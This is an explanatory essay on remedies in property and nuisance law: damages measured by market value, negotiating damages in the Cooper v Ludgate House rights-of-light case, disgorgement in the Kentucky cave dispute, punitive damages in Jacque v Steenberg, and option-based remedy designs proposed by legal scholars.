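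Lasting harm is not necessarily a continuing nuisance. In *Jalla v Shell* (2023), Nigerian landowners argued that oil from a 2011 spill at sea was a continuing nuisance for as long as it stayed on their land. The UK Supreme Court disagreed because the spill was a single event. Otherwise, a polluter could face claims indefinitely over one accident.

A buyer also needs to know which kind of award the seller received. Under repeated awards, the buyer gets the right to sue for future dust and will pay nearly the full price of a clean house. After a permanent award, the seller has already collected the money for future dust, so the buyer should pay up to $100,000 less. But he will pay less only if he can find out about the award, so a court that wants it to bind later owners should have it recorded with the title to the land.

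If the factory made a yearly payment for as long as the dust fell, it would save money by stopping, and nobody would need to sue again unless the amount of dust changed. German law does something similar for encroaching buildings. Common-law courts traditionally award damages as lump sums, but a judge could grant an injunction and suspend it while the factory pays. The main drawback is that the factory might become insolvent and stop paying, whereas a neighbour with a lump sum already has his money.

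### Market value and what the owner loses

American courts usually measure damages for a permanent nuisance by the fall in the property's market value, and for a temporary one by the lost rental value. Many also allow a separate sum for discomfort.

Suppose dust from a factory reduces the price of a family's house from $300,000 to $240,000, and the rent the house could earn by $3,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing that rent for ever is worth $60,000 today, so the two measures give the same loss. If buyers think the factory may close, the price will fall by less, which gives the judge a useful estimate of how long the dust will last. But the price will also fall by less if buyers expect to collect damages, so a judge should estimate what the house would sell for if buyers had no right to them.

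Neither measure covers the whole loss if the family would need $5,000 a year to put up with the dust. A payment for discomfort can cover some of the rest, but it is hard to check, and judges have to avoid counting the same harm twice. Buyers offer less for a dusty house partly because they expect to be uncomfortable in it, so a fall in price already includes some future discomfort, but not the discomfort the family has already suffered.

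English judges treat nuisance as a wrong to the land. The House of Lords held in *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997) that damages do not rise with the number of people in the house. This makes awards more consistent, but a family of six probably suffers more from dust than a person living alone. North Carolina's 2017 statute went further for farm nuisances by excluding payment for discomfort.

Repair costs can also differ greatly from market value. In 2026, the Upper Tribunal, which hears English land-compensation cases, ordered the Environment Agency to pay £3.3 million to reinstate a fifteenth-century house after the agency's flood defences raised the groundwater. Fenwick Elliott's *Upper Tribunal Awards Compensation Following Complex Dispute Over Flood Defence Works* (2026), by the owners' solicitors, notes that the cost of restoring a heritage building doesn't always match its market value.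 Paying the repair cost makes sense when owners intend to stay and do the work, but it overcompensates owners who will sell.

Another approach is to add a percentage to market value, as legislatures have done when the government takes people's homes. Michigan's constitution requires at least 125 per cent of market value for a main residence, and Missouri pays 150 per cent for some property that a family has owned for fifty years. England adds 10 per cent for many displaced homeowners, up to a cap.

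Adding 25 per cent to the $60,000 award would give the family $75,000, which is $25,000 less than its own valuation of $100,000. A neighbour who hardly noticed the dust would get the same bonus. The percentage therefore can't make each award accurate, but it can partly correct market-based awards, which tend to be too low. Missouri's fifty-year rule is meant to identify owners with a strong attachment, though a family can become attached to a house much sooner.

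### A fee for permission

English judges sometimes set the payment at the amount reasonable people would have agreed on for permission if they had negotiated before the invasion began. Lawyers call this negotiating damages.

The best-known early example is *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974). A developer built houses in breach of a restrictive covenant (a promise about the use of land that binds later owners) that protected a neighbouring estate. The judge would not order the demolition of homes that people needed. The estate had lost no market value, so ordinary damages would have been nominal. Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court delivers key judgment on the availability of Wrotham Park “negotiating* explains that the judge awarded what the developer would reasonably have paid for a release from the covenant. He set this at £2,500, which was 5 per cent of the developer's expected profit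 of £50,000.

Claimants later tried to use this measure for many kinds of broken promises. In *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), a former director broke her promise not to compete with the company she had left. Lower courts allowed the company to claim the fee it might have charged to release her from it. The Supreme Court reversed them and, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018), sent the case back for a judge to measure the company's actual financial loss.

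Lord Reed distinguished three situations. Someone who uses another person's property without permission ordinarily owes a fee for the use, even if they do no damage. For a breach of contract, the claimant can recover the fee only if they have lost something that counts as a valuable asset. When a judge awards damages instead of an injunction, the fee is one possible measure, and the judge must choose whichever measure gives a fair equivalent for the injunction. The fee compensates the owner for losing control of the asset. The law firm Stewarts points out that it is not a way to strip the defendant of its gains.

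### The office tower and the two flats

The High Court applied these principles to Arbor, the nineteen-storey London office tower whose neighbours received £850,000. The tower is one of eight large buildings planned for a site near the Thames. Stephen and Jennifer Powell and Kevin Cooper owned nearby flats with rights of light. In English law, someone who has had daylight through a window for twenty years can acquire a right to keep enough of it for ordinary use.

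Neither flat was short of light at the time of the trial, because the developer had demolished an old block opposite in 2019. But in January 2022 the local council passed a resolution that allowed the remaining towers to be built despite the neighbours' rights, leaving the neighbours with only statutory compensation. The resolution did not cover Arbor, which was already standing. In the High Court's *Kevin Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025), Mr Justice Fancourt therefore assessed Arbor's effect without counting the light that the remaining towers would block. On that basis, Arbor made the Powells' living room and main bedroom, and Cooper's main bedroom, too dark for ordinary use without artificial light.

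To restore the light, the developer might have had to demolish Arbor down to the tenth floor. An executive estimated that demolition could cost £15 million to £20 million and rebuilding the whole tower about £225 million. The judge refused the order mainly for these reasons:

- The developer would probably get permission to rebuild, and the council's resolution would then protect the new tower.
- The cost to the developer, the tenants and the public would be out of all proportion to the harm to two flats.
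- The developer had not behaved unfairly. It reasonably believed, until the resolution, that Arbor alone infringed nobody's rights.

The developer wanted to pay only for the fall in the flats' market value, which the judge put at £60,000 for the Powells and £20,000 for Cooper. The judge rejected this measure because it reflects a flat's sale price, while the owners had lost the enjoyment of living there. He added that if the law had limited them to such small sums, there would have been a strong argument for granting the injunction after all. This is a good reason for a judge to consider the measure of damages before refusing an injunction.

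He then imagined a negotiation in August 2019, just before Arbor rose above the ground:

1. Building the full tower instead of a smaller one was worth about £30 million to the developer.
2. The two sides would have settled on 12.5 per cent of this, or £3.75 million, to buy out everyone who might object.
3. About a third, £1.25 million, would have gone to the Powells and Cooper, because six other properties had similar claims.
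4. Dividing that sum according to how much of the tower each flat affected gave £725,000 and £525,000.
5. These figures seemed too high for flats worth around £1 million, and the owners would receive statutory compensation later, so the judge reduced them.

| | Powells | Cooper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's first offer | £36,000 | £23,000 |
| Fall in market value | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Owners' final claim | at least £3 million | at least £3.37 million |
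| Award | £500,000 | £350,000 |

*Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited*, by Maitland Chambers, whose barristers represented the owners, describes the awards as probably a record for negotiating damages over lost light.

### Why the fee can be many times the loss

The Powells' award was more than eight times the fall in their flat's value, and Cooper's was more than seventeen times. Ordinary damages depend on the owner's loss, but a negotiated fee also depends on the developer's gain. If *L* is the least the owner would accept, *G* is the most the developer would pay, and the owner gets a share *s* of the difference, the fee is *L* + *s*(*G* − *L*).

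With *L* at £60,000 and *G* at £30 million, a 1 per cent share produces a fee of about £359,000. If the developer stood to gain only £100,000, the same share would produce £60,400, and even an equal split would produce only £80,000. The owner may have lost the same light in each case.

The share is the weakest part of the method, because judges have little to base it on. Fancourt's 12.5 per cent lay between the 5 per cent in *Wrotham Park* and the one-third that a judge used as a starting point in *Tamares v Fairport* (2007), where a development blocked three windows on a staircase. If Fancourt had changed only the share, the two owners' portion before the final reduction would have been £500,000 at 5 per cent and £3.3 million at one-third.

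Judges limit the fee partly by assuming that both sides are reasonable and neither holds out for a ransom. They also ask whether the deal "feels right". In *Amec v Jury's Hotel*, a hotel had gone almost four metres over an agreed building line. The judge thought its owner would never have paid close to £2.3 million for that strip after buying the whole plot for £2.65 million. These checks prevent absurd awards but make the result hard to predict. In his case, Fancourt cut the sum he had calculated by almost a third at the final check.

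A fee based on the gain gives a developer more reason to ask permission first than damages based on market value do. It should not stop a worthwhile project, because the judge in *Tamares* held that the award must not be so large that it would have prevented the development. The fee takes only part of the gain, unlike a remedy that takes the whole profit of a deliberate trespass.

The developer still seems to have done well by building first. It settled with the other neighbours for £422,500 in total, so with the £850,000 award it paid about £1.27 million. That was about a third of the £3.75 million the judge thought it would have agreed to pay in advance, and the settlements even covered the whole development, not just Arbor. They were low because surveyors for each side had bargained over multiples of a standard "book value" for lost light, which the judge compared to "a ritual dance between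 professionals". He accepted that the prices gave some idea of the likely range, but he did not accept them as direct evidence of what his imagined negotiation would have produced.

Neighbours who learn of these figures may refuse early offers and go to court, but the rules on legal costs discourage them from asking for too much. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Costs, Conduct & Counter-Offers* reports that in November 2024 the developer offered £500,000 to the Powells and £500,000 to Cooper, and that Cooper asked for £7 million. In March 2026 the judge awarded the Powells two-thirds of their costs but Cooper only one-third. Solicitors Journal's *Cooper v Ludgate House* explains that it was not clear Cooper had done worse in court than he would have done under the offer, because accepting it would have meant giving up other rights of uncertain value. The judge reduced Cooper's costs because Cooper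 had shown no real interest in a reasonable settlement.

It is less clear whether someone troubled by dust or noise can claim such a fee. In *Coventry v Lawrence*, Lord Neuberger thought it arguable that damages in place of an injunction could reflect the defendant's gain, but Lord Carnwath was reluctant to allow this for a nuisance such as noise. A right of light is a definite property right that developers regularly buy out, whereas whether noise is a nuisance depends on what is reasonable in the area. But Fancourt's point about enjoyment also applies to noise, and *New light on nuisance*, in Solicitors Journal, suggests that his reasoning may cast doubt on using market value to measure lost enjoyment in nuisance generally.

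No appeal seems to have followed, and Stephenson Harwood's *A Long Shadow* (2026) still discusses the case as a High Court decision. An appeal could have left the owners with nothing for Arbor. Building's *Judge accepts infringement at Bankside Yards scheme but opts to grant damages* reports that Fancourt recognised his choice of comparison might be challenged. He would have found no nuisance if he had counted the light that still reached the flats across the undeveloped land.

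## Taking the profits of a deliberate trespass

If someone crosses a boundary knowing that he has no right to, American courts can take all the profit he made by doing so, not just the fee he would have negotiated for permission. This remedy, called disgorgement, is measured by the wrongdoer's gain instead of the victim's loss. A well-known example is a dispute over a tourist cave in Kentucky, in which the victim had lost almost nothing.

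### A passage Lee could not reach

L. P. Edwards discovered the Great Onyx Cave in about 1916. Its entrance was on land he and his wife owned, three miles from the famous Mammoth Cave. He widened the footpaths, built a hotel near the entrance and paid people to stand beside the roads and persuade travellers to stop. When the developers of a national park tried to buy the cave compulsorily, a jury valued it at $396,000.

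F. P. Lee, who owned neighbouring land, sued in April 1928. He claimed that part of the cave ran under his property, and asked for damages, a share of the profits and an injunction. Witnesses disagreed about where the cave went, and the only way in was through Edwards's entrance. The trial judge therefore ordered a survey, and Edwards asked Kentucky's highest court to stop it.

Commissioner Stanley (1929), in *Edwards et al. v. Sims, Judge*, refused to stop the survey. He began with the old maxim that whoever owns the surface also owns everything above and below it. Judges had often let a landowner inspect a neighbour's mine if he had good reason to suspect that it ran under his own land, and Stanley saw no difference between a mine and a cave. The survey meant entering Edwards's property without his consent, but only briefly, and it would settle whether the cave ran under the neighbour's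 land.

Judge Logan, who dissented, thought a cave should belong to whoever owned the entrance and had explored it. He argued that Lee could never use the passage, so the survey might ruin Edwards without helping Lee. He also pointed out that the maxim, taken literally, would make every flight over someone's land a trespass. This is a good objection, but his claim that Lee owned nothing of value is less convincing, because tourists were paying to see the passage.

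According to the survey, Edwards was showing visitors about 6,450 feet of cave, of which 2,049 feet lay under Lee's land. The trial judge ordered him to stop using that part and to pay a third of his net profits. Edwards appealed against the payment.

### From no loss to a third of the profits

The Kentucky Court of Appeals' *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936) sets out why Edwards expected to pay only nominal damages. Lee could not enter his part of the cave, which was 360 feet underground, and only Edwards had any use for it. The visitors had taken and damaged nothing, and the injunction gave Lee back what he had before.

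A trespasser who uses someone's land usually owes a fair rent, but there is no market rent for a passage with only one possible tenant. The judges reasoned that rent is just a convenient way to estimate how much of a trespasser's profit came from the land itself, so a court can look at the profit directly if there is no rent to use. They compared Edwards to a business that uses another's trade name. The owner of the name may not lose any sales, but the user must still hand over the profits.

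Judge Thomas agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He said he had never seen a case in which a man who grew crops on another's land had to give up all his farming profits. The majority's view of rent partly meets this objection, since a farmer's profit also comes from his labour and equipment, and rent covers only the part that comes from the land.

Lee's side wanted a share of gross profits because the trespass was wilful. The judges allowed only net profits, since that was all Edwards had gained. His net profits rose from $3,090 in 1925 to $24,552 in 1929. Nobody could prove the figures for 1923 and 1924, and the judges counted only the first half of 1930 because Edwards had stopped showing the whole cave later that year. The total was about $70,800, so a third came to about $23,600, plus 6 per cent interest.

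The trial judge based Lee's one-third share mainly on the length of the route. Lee owned 31.8 per cent of the route, but 38.7 per cent of the sights that Edwards advertised (12 of 31). The underground river, which several witnesses considered one of the best attractions, was almost entirely on Lee's side. The judge excluded the hotel's profits.

### The modern American rule

Laycock, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars*, still rely on the cave case. They quote the American Law Institute's 2011 *Restatement* on restitution, under which a claimant must show that the defendant interfered with his legally protected interests but need not show any loss. A conscious wrongdoer, who knows that he is violating another's rights or acts despite a known risk that he is, owes the net profit attributable to the wrong. A California appeals court used the same measure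 in Segal (2014), *American Master Lease LLC v. Idanta Partners, Ltd*, a case about helping others to breach a duty of loyalty. A trespasser who made an honest mistake normally owes only the value of the use, which for land usually means rent.

Separating the profit of the wrong from the profit of the wrongdoer's own work takes roughly four steps:

1. The claimant produces evidence for a reasonable estimate of the profit connected with the wrong.
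2. The defendant proves the expenses that the judge should deduct.
3. The defendant shows how much of the rest came from other sources, such as his own skill or property.
4. If the amount is still uncertain, the defendant bears the risk of error.

In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp* (1940), for example, a film studio had plagiarised a play. The playwrights could never have made the film themselves, and the lower courts did not try to establish whether they had lost money. The US Supreme Court allowed them 20 per cent of the film's profits. Laycock and colleagues explain that this was the lower court's most generous estimate of what the copied material had contributed.

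A saved expense also counts as a gain. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co* (1946), a business secretly used a man's stored egg-washing machine for three years and had to pay him for the benefit, although he did not need the machine and had not noticed it was being used.

### Why Steenberg paid more than it saved

The Wisconsin company that hauled a mobile home across the Jacques' field had also trespassed deliberately without doing any measurable harm. Its gain was the expense it saved by avoiding the only other route, a private road with a sharp bend and up to seven feet of snow. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (1997), Justice Bablitch explains that the couple had lost land worth over $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, and did not want anyone on their property. When the company's assistant manager asked on the day of the delivery how much money it would take, Mr Jacque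 replied that it was not a question of money.

According to one employee, the assistant manager then told his men to get the home in any way they could. He denied some of what the employees said about him. A sheriff's officer gave him a $30 citation.

The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. Wisconsin allowed punitive damages, which punish and deter, only alongside compensatory damages, so the trial judge cancelled the $100,000. The state's Supreme Court restored it and made an exception for intentional trespass to land. Bablitch thought that $31 would not deter a company that delivers mobile homes for a living, and that the company would lose money by trespassing only if the award exceeded its profit.

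Disgorgement would have cost the company much less than the jury's award. Suppose that crossing the field saved it $1,500 in snow clearing and labour. The award was about 67 times that sum. Giving up only the $1,500 would leave the company exactly as well off as if it had used the road, so it would have no financial reason to obey the Jacques next time.

The US Constitution forbids grossly excessive punitive damages. Judges consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what other penalties the law provides. Bablitch dismissed the ratio of 100,000 to 1 because the single dollar was symbolic. He also gave little weight to the maximum statutory penalty of $1,000, since he thought the legislature had not had such brazen conduct in mind. This second argument is harder to accept, because the statute covered entering land after the owner had forbidden it,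 which is what the company did.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It allowed exceptions where especially bad conduct causes only a small economic loss, and the Jacques' award might well qualify.

### Prices, sanctions and the chance of getting caught

Calabresi and Melamed think a robber should pay more than the value of what he took, partly because robbers often escape. They would want this even if every robber were caught, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by paying the official price. They therefore add "an undefinable kicker" to the value of the thing taken.

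They do not say how large this extra penalty should be, but we can work out a minimum. Suppose a trespass earns the trespasser $90,000 and does $1,000 of harm, and the owner discovers it half the time and always sues when he does.

| What the trespasser pays if caught | Amount | His expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation for the harm | $1,000 | $89,500 |
| The whole profit | $90,000 | $45,000 |
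| Twice the profit | $180,000 | $0 |
| Three times the profit | $270,000 | –$45,000 |

If the trespasser only has to give up his profit, he ends up with nothing when he is caught and $90,000 when he isn't, so his expected gain is $45,000. He does better by staying away only if the total payment exceeds $180,000. In general, if *G* is the gain and *p* the probability that he has to pay, the payment must exceed *G*/*p*.

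The minimum payment is lower if the trespasser could have bought permission. If the owner would have accepted $60,000, the trespasser would have earned $30,000 by buying permission first, so any payment above $120,000 would make that the better choice.

The Jacques were watching, so the trespass was certain to be detected. But few people would hire a lawyer to win $1. Bablitch noted that a large award also gives landowners a reason to sue. If each trespass saves the company the assumed $1,500, an award of $100,000 would cancel its expected gain even if only about one in 67 such trespasses led to a judgment.

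In *Prices and Sanctions*, the law and economics scholar Robert Cooter (1984) distinguishes a price, which someone must pay to do what the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what the law forbids. He explains that the exact size of a price matters because raising it from $100 to $200 stops everyone whose gain is between the two. A sanction only has to be large enough that most people obey, and doubling it after that changes little.

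Cooter concludes that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm. Trespass calls for sanctions under this rule, since a court could easily find out that the Jacques had said no but could not easily find out what their refusal was worth to them.

If every trespass led to a judgment, disgorgement would leave the trespasser indifferent between crossing and staying away. When some trespasses escape judgment, disgorgement is too low a price to deter them, and the *Restatement* does not use it to impose a penalty. A court that wants to deter hidden trespasses therefore needs punitive damages or a criminal fine as well. Edwards, for example, kept whatever he had earned from Lee's passage before 1925.

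### Why should the victim get the money?

Lee received about $23,600 for the use of a passage he could not have entered, which looks like a windfall. Laycock and colleagues reply that disgorgement returns the wrongdoer to his original position, as damages do for the victim. Their reply explains why Edwards should lose the money but not why it should go to Lee.

A better reason to give the money to the victim is that somebody has to bring the case. Lee's side had to fight for years, through several appeals and a trial record of ten volumes, which nobody would do for a dollar. The reward could still be smaller than the whole sum. Indiana, for example, takes three-quarters of any punitive damages for a public fund. But a state that takes too much will leave victims with little reason to sue.

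Calabresi and Melamed also suggest that the extra money may not be a pure windfall, because an injury hurts more when the victim knows it was deliberate. This seems right for the Jacques, who had refused the company directly. It is less persuasive for Lee, who might well have welcomed tourists under his land if he had been paid.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey 2026). The Commission had sought more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch over fraudulent penny-stock schemes (Faegre Drinker 2026). Sripetch argued that it had to prove investors' losses. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument in another case, partly because paying investors who had lost nothing would give them a windfall. The Supreme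 Court's decision does not bind state judges in trespass cases, but it relies on the same traditional principles.

### Was a third the right share?

Lee would have received about $22,500 based on the exact length of his passage, or $27,400 based on his share of the advertised sights. These figures are fairly close, but both leave out what Edwards contributed by finding the cave, making it safe and advertising it. The judges deducted Edwards's expenses but did not mention any allowance for his own labour. If that labour was worth $2,000 a year, deducting it would have reduced Lee's share by about $3,700.

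Another measure is how much less Edwards would have earned without the passage. If the rest of the cave would have brought in 80 per cent as much, the trespass accounted for only 20 per cent of his earnings, or about $14,200. The figures for 1930 suggest that the effect may have been larger. Edwards made $17,241 in the first half of the year and only about $6,100 in the second, when he stopped showing the whole cave. The Depression may explain much of the fall, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a third was too much.

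No formula can precisely divide a joint profit when each contribution is worth less without the other. It is reasonable to make a conscious wrongdoer bear that uncertainty, because he could have agreed on a share beforehand. The same rule would be harsh on someone who did not know he was trespassing, which is a good reason to charge him only rent.

### Crossings that do more good than harm

The cave was worth more to everyone as a single attraction, so a rule that discouraged Edwards from using Lee's passage could have destroyed value. The usual reply is that Edwards could have asked Lee for permission. In a 1996 article summarised by FindLaw, the legal scholar Christopher Wonnell treats deterring people from knowingly bypassing an available market as one of three separate ideas behind "unjust enrichment".

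If Edwards and Lee had agreed to split the $23,600 equally, Edwards would have paid $11,800 for permission. Disgorgement would cost him the full sum if he was caught, so asking first was cheaper if his chance of being caught was above 50 per cent. But neither man could sell the passage to anyone else, and either might have held out for more.

Judge Thomas warned that the majority's approach would let each owner wall off his own section of the cave. He would instead have treated it as one property, owned jointly by everyone above it in proportion to the length of cave beneath their land. Lee would still have received about a third of the profits, but neither owner could have closed the cave to the other, and a court could have appointed someone to run it if they quarrelled. His proposal seems better than the majority's for a cave 360 feet down, where a surface owner has little reason to object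 to visitors. It would be a poor rule for fields, because owners would lose the right to refuse entry.

In an emergency there may be no time to ask permission, and the law then permits the crossing. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly and made the shipowner pay only for the damage.

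Large penalties could also make people who are trying to obey the law too cautious. If a haulier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he has the wrong field, a $100,000 penalty for any mistake would have an expected cost of $5,000, and he might spend nearly that much on an unnecessary detour. Limiting punitive damages to deliberate or reckless trespasses mostly avoids this problem.

The rule still prevents some useful crossings, because an owner may refuse a price far above any harm he would suffer. If the Jacques valued their objection at only $200, the shortcut would have produced a net gain of $1,300. But Mr Jacque turned down an offer to name his price, which is some evidence that he valued it at much more than $200.

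## Using options and protection that changes over time

A factory that owes only ordinary damages for its dust can either pay and carry on or stop and keep its money. In finance, a right to buy something at a set price is a call option. Under rule two, the factory holds a call option on its neighbour's right to be free of dust, whereas under rule four the neighbour holds one on the factory's activity, because he can end it by paying the price the court has set.

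Since the 1990s, a group of mostly American scholars has used this comparison to design remedies that lie between an injunction and damages. Several of these designs have long existed in land law, though some look strange.

### Who should hold the option?

In the earlier model, with all figures in thousands of dollars, a factory gains anything from 0 to 100 by running, its neighbour loses either 20 or 80, and the two cannot bargain. Setting damages at 50 was worth 12.5.

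Under rule four, the court lets the neighbour stop the factory by paying 50. A neighbour who would lose 80 pays, and one who would lose 20 puts up with the dust. The factory therefore runs only when the neighbour's loss is 20, which is half the time. Its gain still averages 50 when it runs, because the neighbour decides without knowing the factory's gain. The expected value is 0.5 × (50 − 20), or 15.

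Rule four does better because the court knows less about the neighbour's loss than about the factory's gain. The loss is always 30 away from the court's estimate of 50, while the gain is on average 25 away. With the price at 50, each option is worth half the average distance, so the neighbour's is worth 15 and the factory's 12.5. If the neighbour's loss were 40 or 60, rule four would be worth only 5, and the factory should hold the option.

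Ian Ayres gives another example in his summary of *Optional Law* (2005). A plaintiff values a right at anything from $5 to $105, and a defendant values it at anything from $40 to $60. A court choosing one owner would choose the plaintiff, whose average valuation is higher, and the right would be worth $55 on average. Ayres would instead give the right to the defendant and let the plaintiff take it for $50. The plaintiff then takes it 55 per cent of the time, when it is worth $77.50 to him on average, and otherwise the defendant keeps it. This raises the average value to about $65.10, close to the maximum of about $65.30 that a court could achieve if it knew both valuations.

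The option should therefore go to the party whose valuation is harder for the court to know. Ayres and Goldbart, in *Optimal Delegation and Decoupling in the Design of Liability Rules*, conclude that a judge in a nuisance case should look for the more efficient chooser and worry less about who initially holds the right. In a dispute over dust, the more efficient chooser will often be the neighbour, because a court can inspect a company's accounts but has no record of how much a family dislikes dust.

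### Forcing the other side to buy

Under rule four, the neighbour must find $50,000 to stop the dust. A put option, which is a right to force someone else to buy at a set price, would give him the same control without the expense. The court would let him choose between an injunction and a $50,000 payment from the factory. He would take the injunction if the dust would lose him $80,000, and the payment if it would lose him $20,000. The factory would therefore run in the same cases as under rule four.

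The factory could also hold a put. It would start with the right to emit dust and could make the neighbour pay it 50 to stop.

| Option | When the factory runs | Factory's average result | Neighbour's average result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory's call (rule two) | Its gain is above 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Factory's put | Its gain is above 50 | 62.5 | −50 | 12.5 |
| Neighbour's call (rule four) | The loss is 20 | 50 | −35 | 15 |
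| Neighbour's put | The loss is 20 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The amount of dust depends on who holds the option, and the type of option determines who pays. A court can therefore give the option to the party likely to choose more efficiently, then divide the money as it thinks fair. It can also mix the two types. *Optional Law* gives the example of a polluter who, under one type, must pay $1 million to pollute and, under the other, receives $1 million to stop. Under a mix, the polluter might choose between paying $800,000 to pollute and receiving $200,000 to stop. Polluting leaves it with $1 million less in payments than stopping in all three cases, so it makes the same decision.

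The West Virginia warehouse case worked like this, although the judges did not describe it that way. The owners of the lot had to choose between paying $17,500 and receiving $2,000, so they were better off paying if the lot and warehouse together were worth more than $19,500 to them.

Ayres gives an encroaching fence as an example of a neighbour's put. The landowner can usually have the fence removed or make the builder pay permanent damages, and taking the damages amounts to selling the strip of land at a price the court sets. Section 915 of the German Civil Code is an even clearer example, because it lets the landowner make the builder buy the strip.

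A put for the party causing the harm is harder to accept. Suppose a farmer has the right to keep pigs beside a house. With a put at $50,000, he could close the sty and make the householder pay him that sum, even if the householder would rather live with the pigs than pay. English planning law has a similar option, but the buyer is a public authority. If a council refuses planning permission and leaves a plot with no reasonably beneficial use, the owner can serve a purchase notice to try to make the council buy it.

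*Forcings* (Fennell, 2014) calls forced ownership a mirror image of eminent domain and argues that it deserves attention even though other forms of government coercion will usually work at least as well. A council can spread the cost of an unwanted plot over its taxpayers, but the householder has to pay $50,000 alone.

### Dividing a right to discourage bluffing

These calculations assume that nobody can bargain. When people can, sellers tend to exaggerate what a thing is worth to them and buyers tend to understate it. Ayres and Talley argue in *Solomonic Bargaining* that a court can reduce this bluffing by giving each side part of the right, so that neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling.

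In their example, Smith owns land that would be most valuable as a shopping mall, but if anyone uses it for anything except a horse-buggy factory, the land passes to Jones. Neither can build the mall without buying out the other. If Smith offers too little for Jones's interest, Jones can reply that he would buy Smith's interest at that price.

Business partners sometimes include a similar arrangement, called a "shotgun clause", in their contracts. One partner names a price for half of the business, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. A partner who thinks a half is worth $120,000 but names $80,000 may have to sell for $80,000. The clause works badly if one partner cannot raise the money to buy, because the other can then safely name a low price.

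Ayres and Talley treat damages as another way of dividing a right, since the owner holds it but the other side can take it for a fee. If damages are 50, a neighbour who would lose 20 from a factory's operation might offer his consent for a little less than 50, while one who would lose 80 might pay the factory not to run. The kind of deal he proposes therefore shows whether his loss is above or below 50.

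They prefer a fixed sum to damages based on each neighbour's actual loss. If the award depended on actual loss, the neighbour would know roughly how much the factory would have to pay, but the factory would not, so the neighbour could bluff about that too.

*Ask don't just take* (Engert and Hofmann, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about bargaining, finding in a formal analysis that property rules lead to more efficient deals when each side knows only its own valuation. It also rejects Kaplow and Shavell's guess that this advantage would be too small to outweigh the benefits of letting people take and pay.

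The balance is very fine in the earlier model. When the neighbour could name a single final price, the injunction was worth 12.75. With damages of 50, he has no reason to propose any deal:

- If he would lose 20, he would like to charge 60 for his consent, but the factory can take the right for 50.
- If he would lose 80, paying the factory not to run costs too much, because he would also have to pay factories that never intended to run.

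The value therefore stays at 12.5. Damages of 80 do slightly better than the injunction. If the neighbour would lose 20, he now sells his consent for 60, and the average value is 24. If he would lose 80, the factory runs only when its gain is above 80, and the average value is 2. The average across the two cases is 13.

So Ayres and Talley are right that some liability rule can do better than an injunction here, but only by $250. The same damages of 80 are worth just 8 if the parties don't bargain, and Farnsworth's evidence on litigants suggests that they often won't. A judge who raised damages to 80 to encourage deals would take a substantial risk for a small gain.

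### Taking and taking back

Ayres and Balkin (1996), in *Legal Entitlements as Auctions*, extend the idea of options to repeated takings. They point out that an injunction can be seen as a liability rule with a price so high that hardly anyone pays it. They then question whether the first taking should be final. If the other side can take the right back at a higher price, and so on for several rounds, the dispute becomes an auction in which the bidders pay each other.

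Suppose the factory can start by paying 50, and the neighbour can then stop it by paying 70:

1. A neighbour who would lose 80 pays the 70, and one who would lose 20 lets the factory run.
2. The factory does not know which neighbour it has. Half the time it will run and clear its gain minus 50. The other half, it will collect 70 for a right that cost 50.
3. It therefore starts whenever its gain is above 30.
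4. It ends up running in 35 per cent of cases, with an average gain of 65 and a loss to the neighbour of 20.

The expected value is 0.35 × 45, or 15.75, which is more than under rule two or rule four. But taking and taking back involve 1.05 payments per case on average, compared with 0.5 under rule four. If each payment cost the courts more than about $1,400 to supervise, rule four would be better.

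Kaplow and Shavell objected to take-back rights because nobody can take back a clean stream once it is dirty, and because the two sides may keep taking from each other forever if the price is too low, as in the earlier example of the cars.

Ayres and Balkin reply that the first objection applies only to past harm. A court could lift an injunction when the factory paid, and reinstate it if the neighbour then paid more. Rising prices also answer the second objection, because the contest ends when the next price exceeds what the thing is worth to the person who would have to pay it. Someone who expects another person to take the thing from him will also be less keen to take it in the first place. These replies work fairly well for a continuing nuisance between two parties, but a company can hardly build and staff a factory if it might have to stop and restart several times.

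### Owners who name their own price

The court or legislature still sets the prices in all of these designs except the shotgun clause. In *Revealing Options* (2005), Lee Anne Fennell proposed that the holder of the right set the price instead, and that others could then take the right at that price without further consent. This would use what the holder knows about his own attachment to it.

The owner will name an enormous price unless exaggerating costs him something. One solution is to tax him on the price he names. Suppose his house is worth $300,000 to him. If he names $300,001 instead, he gets an extra dollar if someone buys the house, but pays slightly more tax whether or not anyone does. The higher price may also drive a buyer away, but he loses almost nothing if it does, because he keeps a house worth $300,000 to him.

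He therefore does best by naming his honest price if the annual tax rate equals the annual chance that someone would buy at that price. If that chance is 5 per cent, the tax must also be 5 per cent, or $15,000 a year. He would overstate the price if the tax were only 2 per cent and understate it if the tax were 8 per cent.

Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed a tax of this kind on nearly everything people own, all of which would always be for sale. *Property Attachments* (Fennell 2019) criticises their plan and considers it an unusually bold challenge to traditional ideas of ownership. The chance of a sale differs from one house to the next, so a single tax rate would make some owners overstate the value of their homes and others understate it. A family that would hate to move would also have to pay more tax than its neighbours every year, or risk losing its home to a stranger.

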